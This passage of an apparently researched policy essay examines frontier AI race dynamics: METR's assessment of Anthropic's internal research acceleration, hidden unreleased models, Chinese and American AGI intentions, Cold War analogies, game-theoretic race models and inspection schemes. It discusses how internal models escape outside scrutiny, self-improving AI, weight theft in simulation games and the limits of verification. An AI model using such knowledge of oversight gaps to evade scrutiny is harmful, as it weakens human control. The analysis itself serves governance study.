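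The published numbers are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but not that its pace doubled, because some reasonable analyses show hardly any change. To accept the doubling, readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, which is a good reason to trust it. But it depends on companies for access, and one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Goudsmit's team at Strasbourg had an advantage here, because it did not need the German physicists' permission to report what was in their files.

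Even so, METR gave outsiders information that no test of released models could have provided. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models continued the faster trend, which made that explanation hard to defend.

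METR also compared what Anthropic said publicly in August with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, the public risk report acknowledged that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative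 than "less than two." In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

### When a lead can grow by itself

Hidden progress matters more if AI speeds up AI research. If research moves twice as fast, a release delay of three and a half months hides progress that would once have taken seven. An internal model can also help its developer build the next one, while competitors have to work with whatever is public. A wartime reactor produced plutonium, but it didn't help physicists design the next reactor any faster.

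Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three for the total to double to four, so researchers would have to improve methods three times as fast as before.

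Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for the increase in labor is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest ideas running out. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence. Their average roughly matches Cotra's figure only because the calculation gives labor and compute equal weight. If experiments matter more, even a huge increase in labor would speed up overall progress less than the calculation implies.

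Progress could keep accelerating if better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for one. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

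Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

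Both reports could be right. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or have more to gain from them. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with some companies having sped up a lot and others hardly at all. Google's report at least shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster. But Google was assessing itself, whereas METR examined Anthropic from outside. The News International reported that by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The models may have improved enough within weeks to account for the change, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser than what the October report measured.

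The disagreement means that a hidden lead of three months could stay at three months or grow much longer. To tell which, a rival government would have to know how fast the internal models are improving, and companies treat that information as one of their most sensitive secrets.

### Internal models in China

Much less is public about internal models in China. METR has done pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but lists no Chinese partner. The best evidence is indirect. MiniMax has acknowledged that it is developing M4.1, and the July talks between Chinese officials and AI companies reportedly covered unreleased models. So such models exist, but their capabilities are unknown.

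The missing information could make the published capability gap wrong in either direction. If each country's released models are some months behind its internal ones, then:

gap between internal models = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

If released Chinese models trail released American ones by six months, and American companies hold their models back for three and a half months, the real gap depends on how long Chinese companies wait to release theirs. It would be nine and a half months if they released everything at once, and six months, the same as the published figure, if they waited as long as American companies do. They would be secretly ahead only if they held models back for more than nine and a half months.

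The delay before release is probably shorter in China than in the United States. Over a dozen Chinese developers compete for customers, and most have few chips to spare for running a large model that earns nothing. The chip shortage also limits how good a hidden Chinese model could be. These are reasons to doubt that a company has a large secret lead, but they would apply less to a project that the state paid for and supplied with chips.

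Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. The British watched German physicists in 1943 for the same reason. But recruitment would reveal less once AI could do more of the research, because a secret program would need fewer well-known people.

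### Who has to report internal use

A few laws cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the most direct. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers of frontier models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, not benchmark scores, so an official who reads one may not learn how far the internal model is ahead of the public one.

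The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that relies on an internal model to build its public service might not qualify for the exemption, but an experiment like Model 2 could well fall outside the law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. China's new export registration covers only technology going abroad and informs only the Chinese government.

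American companies also let evaluators in voluntarily. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to redact some of their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). CAISI's testing of unreleased American models was also voluntary when Delaney and Acharya proposed starting it earlier in development.

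A foreign legislature can demand little from an American company, as a British parliamentary committee has found. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions in METR's report. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information, even to the committee. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Mowshowitz wants the US Congress, which has more power over the company, to subpoena the evidence.

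## Evidence of what a rival intends

If Congress obtained METR's full report and a copy reached Beijing, Chinese officials would learn how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not whether the American government had decided to reach superintelligence first. A country would need much the same models, chips and engineers to pursue superintelligence as to automate its offices and factories, so a rival could not infer its intent from its capability and resources.

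Analysts have argued for years about whether China is racing toward human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Qian, in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, suggests first asking what people mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Shanghai has an "AGI Bar" that makes fun of the hype, so use of the term alone is weak evidence of a race. A stricter test is whether the government or the leading developers expect AGI within years and are concentrating their resources on building it first.

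### The case that China is racing

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, traces the goal of AGI through eight years of official documents. The government's 2017 AI plan included research on general AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping called for "disruptive" breakthroughs at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson thinks frontier research and wide adoption are two parts of one strategy, so evidence of adoption isn't evidence against a race to AGI.

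These documents show that Chinese leaders have long wanted to lead in AI, but they are weaker evidence of a race to AGI. Xi did not use the term "AGI" in his 2018 speech, so Johnson has to argue that the speech presupposed it. Some of the local initiatives were also modest, such as a contest in Inner Mongolia that drew about 120 companies.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which does many tasks but does not match people at every one. The Politburo used the term in the spring of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, People's Daily then published an article explaining it as general-purpose AI.

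In March 2026 the term AGI appeared in China's new Five-Year Plan, in a promise to explore ways of developing it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the modest reading of the term no longer works, because the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models. The argument is good, but the commitment is small. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and Trivium China considers "explore" a hedge.

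Even Chinese specialists may not read the clause as Qian does. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The essay was published in June, but the latest Chinese policy Lu mentions dates from January, so it may have been written before the plan.

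Company leaders are much blunter. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described AGI to investors as the company's "main quest", according to leaked minutes analyzed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such statements are the best evidence for a race, but they concern companies, not the state.

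### The case that China has several aims

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026). Chan thinks China is running several races at once, for efficient models, wide adoption, robots and self-sufficiency in chips. The official targets fit this description. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government wants AI in use across 90 percent of the economy by 2030 and that the United States has no such goal.

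Spending seems to support Chan too. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. But Chinese companies have less capital and can't legally import the best chips, so their budgets may reflect those limits rather than what they want.

State spending is better evidence, because officials choose where the money goes. ChinaTalk found that a much-publicized national AI project had spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. In a later program for "AGI", a ministry asked for data centers with just 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but the money was for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials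 as well as AI models. Chan does see one "Manhattan Project-like" program in China, for making chips, but those chips could serve any of the aims under dispute.

ChinaTalk also reported that Chinese buyers added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over small and often underused sites. This was strong evidence that China was not racing, because a shortage of chips could not explain it. The evidence is now partly out of date, since Huawei's Horinger campus alone held an estimated 113,000 chips by the fall of 2026.

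### Work that fits either aim

A country racing to AGI with too few chips would also work hard on efficiency, and it might build robots to help reach AGI. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes believe AI has to act in the physical world and learn from the results before it can match people. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the use of AI across that city as a way to expose it to real problems and so support progress toward general AI. Liang disagrees and expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later. An analyst therefore can't simply treat work on robots as evidence of practical aims.

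Coding tools are just as ambiguous. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said that its system had discovered over 100 neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks both are attempting the kind of self-improvement that American companies talk about, though neither used the phrase. But they may just want cheaper software and faster research. State-backed laboratories also present AGI research as part of the government's adoption policy, so official labels are a poor guide to what they are working on.

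A May article in the party journal *Qiushi* can support both sides. In it Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state think tank, wrote about winning the lead in industrial applications of AI, but also wrote that AI was moving toward "self-evolution" and that Chinese companies could often overtake their rivals on key technologies within one or two generations of models.

The evidence best fits a split between companies and the state. DeepSeek and a few others seem to be pursuing AGI in earnest, while the government wants to lead in AI for many reasons and has not visibly committed itself to a sprint. Confidence in this view of the government has weakened during 2026. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. In November *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion"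 could threaten human survival. That may have been only the journal's view, but someone close to the leadership evidently takes very powerful AI seriously. This could lead to caution as easily as to a race.

### How American aims look from Beijing

Lu concludes that the United States treats AGI as "the ultimate goal of technological innovation". The evidence includes the Stargate data centers, export controls, and the Genesis Mission, a presidential order of November 2025 that brought frontier models into national research on energy, materials and other sciences. The goals of American executives also encourage this reading. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants AI to be building its own successor by 2028.

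Lu is right about the companies but less convincing about the government. Lu dates American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, reading as much into an old document as Johnson does into China's 2017 plan. Most of the $650 billion is private money that competing companies are spending to sell services. This spending may look like a national effort from Beijing, just as Alibaba's can from Washington.

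Chip controls are the American policy that is hardest to dismiss as evidence of intent. In a Guancha.cn interview cited by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that three administrations have shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. This describes the policy fairly but doesn't establish the motive, because Washington would restrict the same chips whether it wanted to keep them from the Chinese military, stay ahead commercially or reach superintelligence first.

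Chinese officials also watch how America uses its models. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) accuses the United States of militarizing frontier AI, citing a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos in offensive cyber operations. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes software flaws easier to turn into weapons, according to the Associated Press. Using a model against foreign networks would be good evidence of hostile intent, but not of a plan to build superintelligence.

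Some Chinese interpretations of American intentions treat any evidence as confirmation. In Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which draws on the Chinese newspaper Global Times, experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. By that reasoning, nothing an American said about the pace of AI could count against the theory. Americans reasoned the same way in 1944 when they took harmless German physics papers for a trick.

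Observers can also read too much into small events. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, boarded the president's plane during a refueling stop on the way to Beijing. Some people took this apparently last-minute decision as a subtle signal to China about chips. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that, according to Nvidia sources, the company had arranged the pickup two days earlier.

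### Statements, leaks, money and chips

Public statements are easy to make, and the speakers often gain from them. Zhipu's chief executive explained the company's route to AGI in an interview just before its shares went on sale. In the United States, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Scale won a $249 million defense contract in the same period. The warning may have been sincere, but a company that sells AI to the military benefits when Congress worries about China.

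Leaks are better evidence when the speaker expected privacy. But Liang was trying to persuade investors, and Fortune (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified the leaked transcript. The transcript does have some independent support, because in June, before the leak, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at an online meeting with investors.

Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek, nearly half of that funding round. This is harder to fake than a speech, though it also kept him in control of the company. Rumors that a state chip fund would lead the round proved wrong, which is mild evidence that DeepSeek is not the center of a state program.

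The allocation of scarce chips should reveal priorities even better, because giving them to one company means refusing another. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the bigger internet companies got. A government rushing to AGI would probably have given DeepSeek high priority. But Liang reportedly said that the other companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get "noncompliant" ones. The 16,000 figure is also uncertain, because TechNode says DeepSeek plans to install 160,000.

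None of this evidence would reveal a recent secret decision. The Allies took more than a year to become confident that Germany was not building a bomb. A government's decision to start an AI sprint could stay hidden just as long if the government at first used only people and chips it already had.

### Signs of a concentrated state program

ChinaTalk proposed two signs that China had begun to race: a radical centralization of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The first is the better sign, because leaders who were racing might talk about AGI either more, to mobilize the country, or less, to hide what they were doing.

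Even centralization needs care. In the Five-Year Plan, the government told officials to coordinate where computing centers go. This sounds like the start of a concentrated program, but DigiChina's *Forum* explains it as an attempt to stop local governments from wasting money on data centers nobody needs. More specific signs would be harder to explain away:

| Sign, in either country | Innocent explanation |
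|---|---|
| Competing companies give up chips to a single project | A merger, or a rescue of failing companies |
| Leading researchers at several companies stop publishing at about the same time | Commercial secrecy, or new export rules |
| The same researchers leave their companies without announcing new jobs | A start-up that has not gone public |
| Large data centers fill with chips, but no product or customer appears | Weak demand, or delays in installation |

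Any one of these could have an ordinary cause. Several within a few months would be strong evidence, because a merger at one company, for example, would not explain why researchers at others had gone quiet.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* infers Chinese aims from scientific papers. Analysts who do this already know who works on what, so they would probably notice if the main authors at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all stopped publishing at once. Chinese analysts watching the more secretive American companies would have to rely more on job changes and absences from conferences. They could also watch for the US government taking over work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do separately. Congress would normally have to approve the money for this, but during the war Stimson told only a few of its members about the bomb.

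On the public evidence, neither country had reached this point by December 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing, and Huawei was selling chips to companies that compete with one another. American companies were still competing for customers. China's travel curbs and export registration give the state more control over developers but have not brought them together.

Some of these signs would also appear late. New construction can give outsiders more than a year's warning, as it did at Horinger. But a government that took over data centers already in operation could begin within weeks, and satellite images would show no change.

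## Whether better information restrains a race

Even if analysts in Washington or Beijing established that the other side was not sprinting toward superintelligence, their own government might not slow down. The United States learned during the Second World War that Germany was far behind, and in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union was, and both times it kept building weapons. Researchers who model races mathematically disagree about whether seeing a rival's progress helps. In some models it makes both sides take more risks, while in others neither side can hold back without it.

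### The missile gap

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the United States has twice raced against a rival that was not racing, first in the Manhattan Project and then in the build-up of nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles. Belfield thinks that accurate information could have prevented both sprints, and that their main effect was to bring the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missiles by about five years.

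The missile scare began in 1957. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the military, did not join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

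American intelligence revised its estimate of Soviet ICBMs in 1961. By Ellsberg's account, it had found exactly four, all at one site, Plesetsk, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets were probably not planning a surprise attack, because they could have built far more missiles since their first test and had let pass the only years in which such an attack might have disarmed the United States. The count was good evidence of intent because a disarming attack needed hundreds of missiles, and missiles have few other uses. A count of AI chips would be weaker evidence of intent because chips have many uses.

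In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that Khrushchev hoped the Americans would give up if they believed they were far behind. The Americans built faster instead. The researchers also suggest that the Soviets might have prevented the race by credibly revealing their true capabilities. But the side that is behind often has the most to hide, and the Soviets would have had to admit to an enemy that they had almost no missiles.

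### What the truth changed

Learning that there was no missile gap did not visibly slow the American program. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, at least 25 times as many as when it learned this. Secrecy can explain only a little of the growth. The government classified the new estimate above top secret, but in an October 1961 speech a senior defense official, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know that Washington had seen through their bluff. A better explanation is that the Soviets, who had only four missiles in 1961, could still have had a large force by 1965, and they did eventually build one.

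Something similar happened at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. In the fall of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb program to deter, and he resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. The authorities threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed why he was going, so some of his colleagues may not have known what he had heard. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone knew there was no German bomb to deter, but the work continued until the first test in July and the bombing of Japan in August. Also in July, Leo Szilard and about seventy other scientists petitioned the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but they did not ask it to stop the project.

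Albert Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. That knowledge might have made a difference in his case because he would have had it before he acted. By late 1944 it would probably have had less effect, because the project had factories and a huge staff, and the United States was also at war with Japan.

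One reply to Belfield is that racing was right given what people knew in 1942. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified an enormous effort, and the effort looks like a mistake only in hindsight. Belfield largely agrees and calls the early decisions defensible. This is a good defense of starting the project, but it does not justify continuing after the reason for it had gone. Reliable news of Germany's decision would have been most useful in the summer of 1942, before the Americans had built their plants, but the British became confident of it only at the end of 1943. Even with such news in 1942, the Americans would have needed to keep checking that Germany had not reversed its decision.

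Better information can also reveal that a race is real. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build its own atomic bomb, and it took four years. Accurate reports from Soviet laboratories in 1946 would have alarmed Washington. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, advocates of an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb later used inflated estimates of Soviet capability to win their case.

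Sometimes a government receives accurate information about a rival and doesn't believe it. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it did. The Soviets had no good way to check this. Their leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

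### How knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what would happen if rival teams knew more about each other. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is

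- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore accept defeat as long as

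s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If its rival is close behind, the leader has to take more risk to keep its lead.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. If the teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose µ/(2e), again up to 1. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

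| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.1 and 0.1 | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Shared knowledge is dangerous for the evenly matched teams in the first row, because the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. It removes the danger in the lopsided race in the second row, because the leader sees that its rival is too far behind to threaten it. On average, shared knowledge increases the danger in this example, because it adds more in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

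But the result depends on the values of e and µ. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. So even in this model, openness can help when the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but that finding has little relevance to 2026, because Anthropic and DeepSeek now know quite well how good their own models are. In 2013 nobody knew how to build powerful AI, and teams could hardly judge their own chances.

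### When the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their version, a team that leads by k points in score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.4, a team wins 69 percent of the time if m = 2 and 98 percent of the time if m = 10. In the researchers' main example (enmity 0.9, µ = 1.44), shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

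Luck makes the difference because it reduces what a team gains by cutting corners. If the smallest lead settles the race, two teams that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut them. If luck can overturn a small lead, the extra danger isn't worth it. The researchers also tested a version in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. This makes races more dangerous in all three cases, because each team bears less of the harm from its own recklessness, but the switch at m = 6 appears even without this change.

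In a shorter summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI companies publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. That evidence has weakened because several of those companies have since become more secretive. Also, a company that invests in safety may still invest too little.

The historical cases don't settle the matter either. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the missile gap as a race that private information made worse, which fits the years up to 1961. After that, the American and Soviet governments both knew the United States was far ahead. Their model implies that such a race should ease, yet the American missile force grew faster than ever.

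Frontier AI has so far lacked the finish line that both models of a race assume. Companies release one AI system after another, and a developer that is six months behind can still sell its product and try again. The current race is therefore less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues imagined, and that favors openness. If AI speeds up its own development so much that a small lead becomes permanent, openness could become more dangerous at the time when governments most want it.

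*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests how people behave when they can see a rival. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs, and in each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just made one, and players who fell behind also took more risks.

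The two researchers planned to test whether higher risks or personal caution made players act more safely, and found no clear effect of either. They examined the opponent's influence only afterwards, so that result needs replication. All the players could see each other's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have been better. It does suggest that a rival's visible actions matter as much as how far ahead it is.

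### Seeing a rival stop

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch a rival and respond, which changes the argument. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By the fall, he was calling for companies to pace frontier development so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

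In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. Going further raises a company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop by the point where going on alone would no longer be worth the risk. A company that stops there can count on the other to notice and do the same. If the companies learn of each other's stops too slowly, stopping first just gives away the lead. They may then never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

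Partial improvements in visibility can destroy an agreement that would have held when the companies knew less. If each is only moderately sure that the other is rational, faster detection means that each loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, the agreement holds again.

The same two economists apply this reasoning to internal models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let companies speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Companies that keep level with it face no danger. Each sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, when a model comes out, so a company that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

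| Danger of racing ahead | Can companies hold back together? |
|---|---|
| Low | No, however quickly they see each other's models |
| Medium | Yes, if the delay is short enough |
| High | Yes, whatever the delay |

Visibility decides the outcome only in the middle row. When the danger is high, fear of disaster is enough to hold companies back, provided they recognize the danger. The relevant delay is the time between an AI model's use inside a company and its release, which seems to be two to four months for leading American models. Nobody can say whether that is short enough, because the theoretical model's units of time don't translate into months.

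The model also assumes that an unreleased AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody. But a developer can use an unreleased system to help build the next one, so a company that cheated could get further ahead in the same time. It would also face the danger sooner, which is a reason not to cheat. The net effect is unclear, but the basic argument for shortening the delay still holds, because an agreement to slow down is easier to keep if cheating shows quickly.

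### Spying on a rival's models

A government that wants to know about a rival's internal models can spy or negotiate access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a hypothetical US government project to build AGI include a specialized body to track adversaries' AI progress. The body would also plan for emergencies such as a rival reaching AGI first or stealing the project's model. A permanent staff would be an improvement on 1942, when Compton and Urey had to guess at German progress from their own. But the body should not belong to the project it advises, whereas Groves's intelligence staff did.

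Spies can find undeclared models that inspectors may never see, but they can also steal them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players repeatedly stole model weights or secret methods, and often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. This evidence comes from a game and relies on the recollections of the people who ran it. But real governments would face the same temptation, since stealing a rival's weights would give them a working model as well as information about the rival's progress.

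Some strategists hope that countries will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this works only if each side can see well into the other's projects. Security would have to keep terrorists out while letting a rival government in. That would be hard to achieve, and a false alarm could lead to an attack. Barnett and Scher favor an international halt, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives, but this weakness seems real.

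### Declarations and inspections

Under an agreement, each country could declare its chips, its large training runs and the capabilities of its best internal models, and let the other side check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from November 2024, reviews the ways of checking:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | How large a model a site could train | Usable at once, given access |
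| Chips report their own location | Whether declared chips have moved | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Whether the chips did what the developer said | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| A secure processor monitors each chip | Whether the chip's work matches the declaration | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Both sides test a declared model on sealed hardware | What the model can do | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not safe from a determined state |
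| Staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Projects that nobody has declared | Strong precedent |

Most of these methods needed years of research, though the report argues that generous physical access can often make up for missing technology. A government that let inspectors walk through its data centers would not have to wait for new chips. The report also recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden buildings, since only a few factories make the best chips.

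A rival would learn little about a particular internal model by counting chips. It would learn far more from sealed tests, which measure the model's abilities directly. Inspectors could also confirm that the weights they tested were the ones the company was using. But they could not test a better model that the company had not declared, and the science of testing is immature. The best sources on undeclared models would be the people who work on them.

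Barnett adds that some places will probably stay closed. Governments may bar inspectors from military sites that hold AI chips, or from secret research even if it has nothing to do with frontier AI. The other side could then never rule out a hidden program, which was Groves's problem in 1944. A country also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte and anyone with access could have kept a copy.

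Inspections can also spread the technology they are meant to monitor, because an inspector who reads a developer's code to confirm the size of a training run may learn how to train a better model. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from a published report for this reason, even though it had invited METR and was not dealing with a foreign government. Sealed hardware is meant to solve the problem by running only software that both sides have approved and releasing only the result, but existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state from extracting other information.

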